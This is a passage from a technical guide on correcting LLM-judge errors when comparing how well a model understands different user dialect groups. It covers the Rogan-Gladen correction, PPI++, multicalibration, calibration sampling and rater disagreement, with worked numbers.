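- replies to requests that have no intent record and contain a usage that outsiders often misread
- a random sample of the replies that the judges passed

Disagreement between LLM judges helps identify answers that are hard to grade. In *CulturalRiddles*, the human graders disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the judges and about 3% of the others. A single rater may therefore not be enough for answers on which the judges disagree.

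The random sample is necessary because judges that share a misreading agree with each other. In the earlier example, the judge with a specificity of 0.40 passed 880 of 1,000 replies to group B, and 120 of those passes were wrong. A random 100 of the 880 passes would include about 14 of these mistakes, while checking only the replies that the judge failed would reveal none of them. In fact-checking, *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claims and sends those "accept" verdicts for checking against evidence.

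An evaluator can't safely use a judge's confidence to decide which passes raters can skip. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the LLM judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident. They also tried sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an LLM, which improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the LLM was one of the three cheaper models. A rater who knows the dialect is more likely than a second LLM to catch what the first missed. If the raters overturn many of the sampled passes for one group, they should grade all of that group's replies until the evaluator has corrected the records or found a better judge.

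## Correcting the gap with labelled samples from each group

A judge that knows what each requester wanted will still make some mistakes. If people who know what the requests meant also label a sample of the replies, called the calibration set, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong for each group and adjust the measured rates.

### Undoing the judge's errors

A group's measured pass rate p depends on its true understanding rate θ and on the judge's sensitivity q1 and specificity q0. Solving the earlier formula for θ gives:

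θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J.

In the earlier example, the model understood 90% of group A's requests and 80% of group B's. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 for both groups, but its specificity was 0.80 for A and only 0.40 for B, so it measured 87.5% and 88%. An evaluator with labels only for group A might use A's error rates to correct both groups:

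A: (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 90%

B: (0.88 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 90.7%

Group A's rate is now right, but the gap has moved from −0.5 points to −0.7, slightly further from the true 10. With group B's own specificity, the formula gives the right answer:

B: (0.88 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35 = 80%

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration set as in the full evaluation, but the share of replies in which the model understood the request can differ between the two. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half the answers were correct and varied the correct share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while the other corrections they compared did not. An evaluator can therefore include more misunderstood requests in the calibration set to measure specificity better.

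Those extra misunderstandings have to be as hard to spot as the model's real ones. Suppose an evaluator writes the wrong replies, and the judge catches 70% of these but only 40% of the model's own mistakes. If the evaluator uses 0.70 as the specificity, the formula gives 89% for group B, which nearly erases the gap.

The estimator is also unreliable when few labelled replies are misunderstandings. If 20 of the labelled replies to group B are misunderstandings, the judge should catch about eight. If it catches six, the corrected rate is 72%, and if it catches ten, the rate is 84%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of models that recommend products and films, had only three labelled examples of one kind for its film catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

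### Starting from the labels instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the share of labelled replies that understood the request, and uses the judge only to refine it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that evaluators now commonly use. For an understanding rate, the formula is:

θ = y + λ(p − r)

Here y is the share of labelled replies in which the model understood the request, p is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies, and r is its pass rate on the labelled ones. Suppose the model understood the request in 84 of 100 labelled replies. The judge passed 91 of those 100, but only 88% of the unlabelled replies. The labelled replies were probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should come down. If λ (lambda) is 0.48, it falls to 84 − 0.48 × (91 − 88) = 82.6%.

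λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get. At 0 the scores have no effect, and at 1 the formula is the original PPI. PPI++ estimates the λ that gives the most precise result, which is lower for a worse judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that with this tuning, the method is essentially never worse than using the labels alone.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that PPI++ remains valid even when the predictions, here the judge's scores, come from a badly wrong model, because it never treats them as the truth. The labelled replies must still be a random sample of the replies under evaluation. If an evaluator instead picks 50 replies that understood group B and 50 that didn't, PPI++ estimates group B's understanding rate at about 55%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 80% on average.

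### How little a weak judge adds

Suppose the judge has graded 1,000 unlabelled replies to group B, and people have labelled another 100 drawn at random, of which 80 understood and 20 did not. For Rogan-Gladen, Lee and colleagues give this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

The number of unlabelled replies is n, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of labelled replies that did and did not understand. For group B:

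(0.00011 + 0.00048 + 0.00038) / 0.35² = 0.0079

The square root is 0.089, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±17 points. Half of the sum in brackets comes from the 20 misunderstandings, and dividing by J² makes the total eight times as large.

The 100 labels alone give a more precise estimate than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The variance of that estimate is 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 = 0.0016, which gives ±8 points. Rogan-Gladen loses precision because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and doesn't use the fact that 80 of the 100 replies showed understanding.

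PPI++ uses both pieces of information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best λ, which for a total of m labels is:

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/n)] = 0.056 / 0.116 = 0.48

With that λ, the variance simplifies to:

variance = [θ(1 − θ)/m] × (1 − λJ) = 0.0016 × (1 − 0.48 × 0.35) = 0.00133

This gives about ±7 points. The next table adds group A, for which 90 of 100 labelled replies understood.

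| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 87.5% ± 2.0 | 88.0% ± 2.0 | −0.5 ± 2.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 90% ± 6.9 | 80% ± 17.4 | 10 ± 18.7 |
| Labels alone | 90% ± 5.9 | 80% ± 7.8 | 10 ± 9.8 |
| PPI++ | 90% ± 4.5 | 80% ± 7.1 | 10 ± 8.4 |

The uncorrected verdicts give the narrowest margin of error, but it is centred on the wrong value. With PPI++, the evaluator can say that the model understands group B less well, by about 2 to 18 points.

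For group B, the judge's 1,000 verdicts improve precision as much as 20 more labels would, and even unlimited verdicts would add only as much as about 23. If the judge scored group B as accurately as it scores group A, the same 1,000 verdicts would add as much precision as about 105 labels. An evaluator should therefore improve the judge, for example with intent records, or buy more labels before paying for more verdicts. A better formula would not help much, because Chen and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts and a large random sample, no standard estimator is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

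Real judges are often this weak. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They treated 10% of the votes as labelled, or 41 to 49 votes per pair of chatbots. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, the labelled votes alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing.

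Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than people alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge's verdicts are unlimited, J has to be at least 0.71 when the true rate is 50%, and their formula implies 0.78 when it is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

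*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise notes that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice, and attributes this partly to methods that treat a model's predictions as equally good throughout the data. Choosing λ separately for each group avoids that problem when a judge is more accurate for one group than another.

### Borrowing error rates from elsewhere

Labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them everywhere. Fiedler tested what happens when two models share one set of error rates. The raw verdicts had wrongly put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, and Fiedler used several methods to correct them. The next table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

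| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

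Applying the same error rates to all models made the reversed result two to three times as large, and the intervals did not reflect the error. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other.

PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval excludes the true figure, and with Gemma 4 31B it barely includes it. Fiedler treats this as a sign that no correction is safe with judges this poor. Chance may also have contributed, because PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when J is low, and all the labelled questions came from one random third of the set, which may have suited Gemma 3.

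Fiedler derives the error that sharing causes. If an evaluator corrects group B with group A's error rates, B's estimate is off by:

[θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Both differences are B's value minus A's, θ is B's true rate, and J is the value for A. In the worked example, the error is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.75, or 10.7 points, which is why group B came out at 90.7%. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that for PPI++ to be unbiased with shared calibration data, λ must equal 1/J, which makes the method the same as Rogan-Gladen.

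Fiedler proposes that before trusting a corrected comparison, evaluators estimate J for each model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ, with a confidence interval for each estimate. Corrected estimates will be unstable if J is low, and the models should not share error rates if ΔJ is far from zero. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 with one judge and −0.35 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero, so evaluators using this check would have had clear evidence against sharing error rates.

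The checks can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. Sharing error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded the true difference. Fiedler therefore treats J and ΔJ as warning signals and doesn't consider a good result enough to justify sharing error rates.

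ΔJ can also miss differences in the judge's errors between groups, because sensitivity and specificity can move in opposite directions. Suppose the judge is stricter with group B, so that its sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and its specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.90. J is 0.75 for both groups, so ΔJ is zero. But the judge measures group B at 70%, and correcting that with A's error rates gives 66.7%. The true gap of 10 points becomes 23, which is worse than the uncorrected 17.5. It is therefore better to also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

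Small calibration sets make every version of the check weak. With 100 labels per group in the main example, ΔJ is −0.40 with a margin of about ±0.33, so the check would barely detect the judge's worse performance on group B. If the judge's specificity for group B were 0.60 instead of 0.40, the check would probably miss the difference, and applying group A's error rates to group B would still shrink the gap from 10 points to less than 5.

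Fiedler compared models answering the same questions, not groups of users, so applying the results to user groups is an inference. The algebra still applies, because it doesn't depend on what distinguishes the two sets of replies. An evaluator needs labels from both groups to find out how much a judge's error rates differ between them.

### Multicalibration

Many judges can give a confidence level as well as a verdict. A judge is calibrated if, when it gives a 70% chance that the model understood, the model did understand about 70% of the time. Multicalibration requires this to hold within each of many groups at once, as well as overall.

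The worked example shows why overall calibration isn't enough. The next table gives the share of replies that really understood, after each verdict.

| | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 97.7% | 36.0% |
| Group B | 86.4% | 33.3% |
| Both groups together | 92.0% | 34.7% |

An evaluator who counts every pass as 0.92 of a success and every fail as 0.347 gets the correct overall rate, 85%. But this also puts both groups at about 85%, so the gap disappears. Using each group's own row gives 90% for one group and 80% for the other.

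*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to judges that compare two answers. CallM is the name of the method. For every group and every band of confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, it requires:

|average of (Y − f) × g × b| ≤ α × τ

Y is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second, and f is the judge's confidence in the first. The indicator g is 1 if a comparison belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if it falls in the confidence band and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is α, and τ adjusts it for how much random variation to expect in that group. The condition requires that the judge not be systematically too confident or too doubtful about any group at any level of confidence.

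CallM adjusts the judge's confidence after the judge has finished:

1. The judge states how confident it is that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. CallM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the result to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. A program called MCGrad searches comparisons that people have labelled for patterns in these numbers that go with too much or too little confidence, and learns to correct them.
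4. The program applies the corrections to new comparisons.

The program looks for patterns itself, so nobody has to list the groups beforehand. Without group labels, though, the theoretical bound on the remaining bias depends partly on how well the numbers capture the group or the judge's errors on it. Labelling which comparisons belong to the group removes that part of the bound.

The experiments covered five collections of human preferences and three known judge biases: favouring an answer because of its position, its length or the model family it came from. Compared with the raw judge, CallM lowered the calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. With the main judge, naming the groups lowered the error further in every case, by an average of about 32% for length. In tests with a different judge or different embeddings, naming the groups usually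 lowered the error but occasionally raised it slightly.

None of the tested groups was a group of users. Two of the collections contain prompts in several languages, but the study didn't compare errors by language. It also tested 1,000 groups formed automatically from the embeddings of prompts and answers, and CallM lowered the largest error among these by a median of 52%. Some of those groups may reflect language or dialect, but the study didn't check this.

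CallM may not find a dialect group without help. It subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's, which removes what the two have in common. Both answers respond to the same request, so much of the information about how the user writes may be lost. An evaluator who wants to protect speakers of South African English should therefore name them as a group.

The method also needs many labels. It worked best on collections with tens of thousands of comparisons. On the smallest, with 709, it lowered the position error only from 15.9% to 13.4%. An evaluator with two groups and a few hundred labels can use PPI++ separately for each group and would gain little from multicalibration. Multicalibration is more worthwhile with thousands of labels and many overlapping groups, though evaluators measuring understanding would first have to adapt it from pairs of answers to single replies.

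Whatever the method, the corrected confidences hold only while the model's performance stays similar. In the worked example, a pass for group B means an 86% chance that the model understood the request, because the model understands 80% of the group's requests. If a new model understood 95% of them, a pass from the same judge would mean a chance of about 97%.

### Choosing which replies to label

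An evaluator should draw a separate random sample from each group. If group B makes up 5% of the data, a random sample of 200 labels from the whole dataset will include only about ten from group B, and the estimate of that group's rate will have a margin of error of about ±25 points.

With 100 labels per group, the margin on the example's gap was ±8.4 points. Reducing it to ±5 takes about 300 labels per group with PPI++, or about 384 without the judge. Giving more labels to the group the judge scores less accurately helps slightly. With 125 labels for group B and 75 for group A, the margin falls from ±8.4 to ±8.2, so equal samples are a reasonable default.

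These figures hold only if requests are independent, but requests from one person tend to resemble each other. If 100 labelled requests come from ten people, and the correlation between outcomes for the same person is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 53 independent requests. The margin of error on group B's rate, estimated from labels alone, then grows from about ±8 points to ±11. It is better to label a few requests from each of many people.

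Subgroups may also need their own labels. Suppose 90% of group B's requests come from younger speakers, whom the model understands 82% of the time, and 10% from older speakers, whom it understands 62% of the time. If the evaluator labels 50 replies to each, a simple average gives 72%. Weighting the two results by their shares of the group's requests gives the correct 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach when errors depend on something like reply length, in which the verdicts are corrected within each subset and the results are then combined.

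The number of combinations grows quickly when groups overlap. Three dialects, three age bands and two genders make 18 combinations, and collecting 100 labels for each would take 1,800 labels. But one label can count towards every group the requester belongs to. With 300 labels spread evenly, each dialect and each age band has 100, and each gender has 150. Each combination has only about 17, so an evaluator could miss a problem that affects only older speakers of one dialect. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should decide which combinations matter enough to need 100 labels each.

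Replies sent to human raters because two judges disagreed are harder than average, but PPI++ would treat them as typical if they were added to the calibration set unweighted. The evaluator can leave them out or weight each label by one over the reply's chance of being selected. Weighting cannot correct for types of reply that had no chance of selection.

Each newly tested model also needs new labels, because PPI++ corrects the judge's verdicts on one model's replies. Reusing old labels with Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model's replies, and that assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test.

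### When the labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If the labellers share the judge's misreadings, the correction will leave those errors in place.

Suppose the model misunderstands 200 of 1,000 requests from group B, and the judge passes 120 of those 200 replies. The labellers know only some of the group's usages, and they pass 100 of the same 120. By their labels, the model understood 900 requests. Against those labels, the judge seems to have a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.80, so its J is 0.76, almost the same as for group A. Neither of Fiedler's checks reveals a problem. Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ both estimate that the model understood about 90% of group B's requests, so the true gap of 10 points disappears from the results.

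The labels therefore have to come from the requesters, from their intent records, or from raters who have passed a comprehension test. If most labels come from raters, the evaluator can ask the requesters to judge a random part of the sample, then report for each group how often the requesters overrule the raters.

Labellers should also not see the judge's verdict before they label a sample. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form, and warns that this pulls the labels towards the judge's. A labeller who is unsure of a dialect has more reason to defer to the judge, so the judge could look most accurate for the group that the labellers understand least.

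### What to publish

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting comparisons between models. For comparisons between groups of users, a report should include:

- each group's measured and corrected rates, and the gap before and after correction
- the result from the labels alone, so that readers can see what the judge added
- how the evaluator chose the replies to label, and whether each group had its own calibration set
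- who labelled the replies, how they knew what the requests meant, and whether they could see the judge's verdicts
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each group, and the differences between groups, all with confidence intervals
- a confidence interval for the corrected gap that covers chance in both the labelled and unlabelled samples, and in the choice of people who wrote the requests

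Readers can redo most of the calculations in this section from six counts per group. For group B, the judge graded 1,000 unlabelled replies and passed 880. Among the 100 labelled replies, it passed 76 and failed 4 of those that showed understanding, and passed 12 and failed 8 of those that did not. If the evaluator used weights or several requests per person, the report should include those details too.

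The evaluator should choose the correction method before seeing the corrected gap, to avoid the temptation to try several and publish the most convenient result. If J is low or the error rates differ sharply, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim. For group B, whose J is 0.35, it is fair to conclude that the model probably understands the group less well, but "the gap is 10 points" is too precise.

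## Scoring when members of the group disagree

Every correction in the previous section needs one correct label per reply, and fluent members of a group don't always agree on one. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, three people who were born in the country and still lived there decided which comments were sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Whether a comment is sexist is more a matter of opinion than what a request means, so annotators may disagree less often about whether a model understood. When they disagree, the evaluator has to find out why before choosing how to score the reply.

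### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because a rater was careless, because the request can reasonably be read in several ways, because members of the group differ among themselves, or because the panel mixes groups that read the request differently. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish these causes.

| Source | Same rater, some weeks later | Written reasons | Author's own answer |
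|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdict often changes | Missing, or the rater rejects them on a second look | Usually matches the careful raters |
| Several fair readings | Verdict may change | Raters describe different wishes, all plausible | Picks one reading, or accepts several |
| Differences inside the group | Verdict usually stays | Reasons differ by age, region or strictness | Matches some members and not others |
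| Differences between groups | Verdict usually stays | Outsiders give a reading that insiders rule out | Usually matches the insiders |

Carelessness is the easiest to check. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid comments with clear answers among the others, and raters labelled 98.3% of these correctly. When shown 96 comments a second time, raters repeated their earlier verdict 93.4% of the time. If slips are random and equally common on all comments, raters slipped on about 3.4% of verdicts. Slips alone would then split a panel of three on about 10% of comments, far below 34%.

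Differences in strictness explain some of the remaining disagreement. The strictest Moroccan rater called 55% of comments sexist and the most lenient called 33% sexist. But the three Egyptian raters each called between 32% and 36% of comments sexist, yet they disagreed on 29.5% of them, so they must also have differed about which comments were sexist.

People are less consistent on hard items. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues picked 50 texts that had divided earlier annotators in each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language. Sixteen people labelled the texts twice, two weeks apart. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. The two figures would have been about the same if everyone had been equally unsure about each text, so the 7.5-point gap reflects stable differences between people, and perhaps some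 memory of the first round. Most of the disagreement on these texts would have occurred even if one person had done all the labelling on different days.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat ratings would also separate ambiguous texts from subjective ones, since raters should change their answers on ambiguous texts but keep them on subjective ones. But when two researchers sorted the texts into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, their categories did not predict how consistent the raters had been. One likely reason is that a rater may see only one reading of an ambiguous text and choose it every time. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

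Written reasons can reveal those unnoticed readings. If one rater fails a reminder because "she wanted it now" and another fails it because its label is "Family call", they agree on the verdict but not on what the user wanted. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) collected reasons in a study of entailment, which means deciding whether a statement follows from some evidence, contradicts it or does neither. Five people judged each of 225 statements against a photo caption, and later against the photo itself. For 170 statements, the disagreement changed in amount or kind between caption and photo. In 157 of the 850 pairs of reasons for these statements, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason.

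Showing people the photos did not reduce disagreement overall. All five people agreed on 105 statements when they saw captions and on 92 when they saw photos. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average change could be due to chance. Giving raters more context, such as a screenshot of the conversation, may therefore resolve some splits and create others. Asking raters how confident they are would also be an unreliable way to find splits, because average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 on unanimous items and about 4.7 on items where people split three to two.

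Raters can also check one another's reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset for which four raters labelled 500 entailment items and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. A rater who rejects her own earlier explanation probably made a mistake the first time. If she stands by it and others accept it, the disagreement is more likely to be genuine.

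The author's answer shows which raters understood the intended meaning. The other raters may still have read the text reasonably, because an author can write something that suggests a meaning they didn't intend.

### What a majority vote does

Suppose 40% of in-group raters and 90% of out-group raters say that a model understood a certain request. If a share w of the panel is in-group, the share of the whole panel that passes the reply is:

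share who pass = w × 40% + (1 − w) × 90%

The next table also gives the chance that three raters drawn at random from such a panel would pass the reply by majority.

| Panel | Share who pass | Chance that a majority of three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in-group | 85% | 94% |
| 50% in-group | 65% | 72% |
| 100% in-group | 40% | 35% |

Each rater's judgment is the same in every row. With a large panel, the majority verdict stays "understood" until in-group raters make up more than 80% of the panel, so giving both groups equal numbers would not change the result. If the disagreement comes from a usage that only in-group members know, the evenly split panel is wrong more often than the in-group panel.

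Majority voting can also distort the gap between two groups' scores when every rater is in-group. Suppose each reply to group A convinces 60% of its raters and each reply to group B convinces 40%. Averaging the verdicts gives a gap of 20 points. With large panels, majority voting passes every reply to group A and fails every reply to group B, which gives a gap of 100 points. Majority voting can also hide a gap. If the shares were 95% and 55%, every reply to both groups would pass, and the 40-point difference would disappear.

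Majority labels look more certain than they are. In the Arabic dataset, one of the three raters dissented on about 43% of the comments whose majority label was "sexist", and a model that sided with the dissenter was counted as wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the data disagreed with the majority label on 30% to 45% of the comments that divided raters, but on only 9% to 23% of the others. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two of the Moroccan raters on 83% to 85% of test comments and with the third, who used the "sexist" label less, on 73%. An evaluator who had hired only the third rater would have given the same judge a much lower score.

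### Keeping the spread of verdicts

Disagreement-aware scoring keeps the share of raters who passed a reply, known as a soft label. The judge then estimates that share instead of giving a verdict. For pass-or-fail ratings, Bazaid and Zubiaga measure the judge's error with the Manhattan distance:

distance = 2 × |s − ŝ|

Here s is the share of raters who passed the reply and ŝ is the judge's estimate of that share. If three of five raters passed a reply, s is 0.6. A judge that estimates 0.9 has a distance of 0.6, and one that outputs only "pass" has a distance of 0.8. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 at worst.

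When group members disagree and the panel is small, even a perfect judge will have an average distance above 0. Suppose 60% of a group would pass a reply, and a judge predicts exactly that share. Three randomly chosen raters can only produce a share of 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, so the judge's average distance is still 0.46. With 12 raters it falls to 0.23. The same judge would score 0 on requests that everyone reads the same way. So if group B's requests divide its members more often, the judge will have a larger distance for group B even if it predicts both groups' shares perfectly.

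The distance also doesn't show whether the judge errs high or low, so an evaluator comparing groups still needs the judge's signed error for each group, which here is the average of ŝ − s.

Training models on soft labels has helped in some tasks, such as finding arguments that leave a premise unstated. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports that a model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, while a model of the same design trained on majority labels found 60.8%. Annotators disagreed most about these cases, and majority voting tended to label them as containing no such argument. The two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not account for the whole improvement.

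Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels generally moved their smaller models closer to the raters on comments that divided the raters, but further from them on unanimous comments. A judge can lower its average distance from the raters by giving uncertain answers on every item, so evaluators should report the distance separately for divisive and unanimous items.

None of the models tested could reliably tell which comments would divide people. Given one divisive and one unanimous comment, the best model ranked them correctly 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 54% to 62%, about the same as a simple program that counted words. Evaluators therefore can't rely on one judge to pick out the contested requests for human review. Disagreement between two judges was a better guide in *CulturalRiddles*.

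### Letting raters accept more than one verdict

Some raters may think that both "pass" and "fail" are reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A soft label hides this if each rater had to pick one answer. The paper compares forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, with response sets, in which a rater marks every reasonable option.

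Suppose 40% of raters accept only "pass", 30% accept only "fail" and 30% accept both. These three shares form a list, θ. Two formulas turn it into what the evaluator sees:

forced-choice shares = F × θ

acceptable shares = Λ × θ

F records how raters who accept both options choose between them, and Λ (lambda) records which options each response set contains. If the raters who accept both all choose "pass", the forced-choice pass rate is 70%. If they all choose "fail", it is 40%. In either case, 70% of raters accept "pass" and 60% accept "fail". These shares add up to more than 100% because raters who accept both are counted in each.

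Forced choice can create a false gap between groups. If group A's raters pass a reply when in doubt and group B's fail it, forced choice shows a gap of 30 points even though the two panels hold identical views. It can also make a good judge look bad, because the judge may choose differently from people when both answers are acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare how often people and the judge accept each answer, and add up the squared differences. If the judge accepts "pass" 90% of the time and "fail" 30% of the time, its shares differ from people's by 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. A perfect match would score 0.

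The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. Judges that ranked highest on forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues found that after calling a text not fluent, some judges would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time and others 53%.

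The human ratings in these experiments are partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how often people would have accepted both options. The 31% figure shows what can go wrong, but an evaluator's own raters may resolve their doubts much as the judge does.

The remedy takes little enough work to use anyway. Evaluators can add a clearly defined third option, such as "It depends which of two fair readings the user meant". If they already have forced-choice ratings, they can collect response sets for a small sample of items. In the experiments, 100 items rated in both formats were nearly as useful as complete data. Evaluators comparing groups need a separate sample for each group, since its raters may resolve doubts differently.

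### Choosing a jury

An evaluator who doesn't want the accidents of recruitment to decide the verdict can choose the panel's composition openly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed doing this with predicted verdicts. Their model learned from 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. To judge a new comment, it works as follows:

1. The user chooses a jury, for example six women and six men.
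2. The program draws many juries of that kind from the people in the dataset.
3. The model predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median of these averages becomes the verdict.

For one jury, the average is:

v = Σ pₖsₖ / n

The number of jurors from group k is pₖ, their predicted rating is sₖ, and n is the size of the jury. With six in-group jurors at 0.4 and six out-group jurors at 0.9, v is (2.4 + 5.4) / 12 = 0.65. The program can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. With a pass mark of 0.5, this means replacing four out-group jurors with in-group jurors, for a jury of ten and two. An evaluator can report the number of replacements to show how much a verdict depends on who is on the jury.

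On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average. A standard classifier, which predicts one rating for everybody, was off by 0.90, and a version of the jury learning model that knew only each person's demographic groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which suggests that people within a group differed a good deal. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The jury learning model's errors for these groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

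When moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the verdict differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. The share of non-White jurors on their juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. Choosing jurors this way is a defensible decision about whose objections should count when scoring toxicity, but jurors who score understanding should have passed a comprehension test. The jurors' verdicts are also predictions based on the dataset's raters, so they can't reflect knowledge of a usage that none of those raters had encountered.

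### How well models predict individual raters

Later work has improved these predictions only modestly. In the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, which Leonardelli and colleagues ran in 2025, 15 teams competed on four datasets covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and entailment. Teams predicted the spread of ratings in one track and each person's rating in the other. The table compares the overall winner's results on irony and sarcasm with those of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better.

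| Measure | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Irony: distance from the spread of verdicts | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Irony: individual verdicts predicted wrongly | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm: error in individual ratings, as a share of the scale | 15.6% | 23.9% |

On irony, the best system mispredicted individual people's yes-or-no verdicts almost as often as a baseline that ignored both the person and the text. The winning team found that examples of a person's past ratings helped a lot, while demographic details barely helped. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better results by including raters' nationality and ethnicity. Raters' explanations helped on both datasets that included them.

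The teams only had to predict ratings from people who had also supplied ratings for training. The results therefore don't show how well such systems would predict a new person's ratings, which an evaluator would need to do when few people in a community are willing to rate.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with more information about groups built in. The model contains a pool of small networks called experts. For each text and rater, it selects two or three experts based partly on the rater's demographics, so that different experts can learn how different groups judge. On the toxicity comments Gordon and colleagues used, it predicted every demographic group's ratings better than jury learning and the other comparison models did.

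It did worse on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, in which 123 people rated each of 350 items. Agreement among raters was similarly low in both datasets, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.27 for toxicity and 0.24 for safety. But demographics predicted who would disagree much less well on safety, so low agreement is not evidence that groups differ. An evaluator has to compare disagreement within groups with disagreement between them before attributing a split to dialect or background.

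### When the author's intention decides

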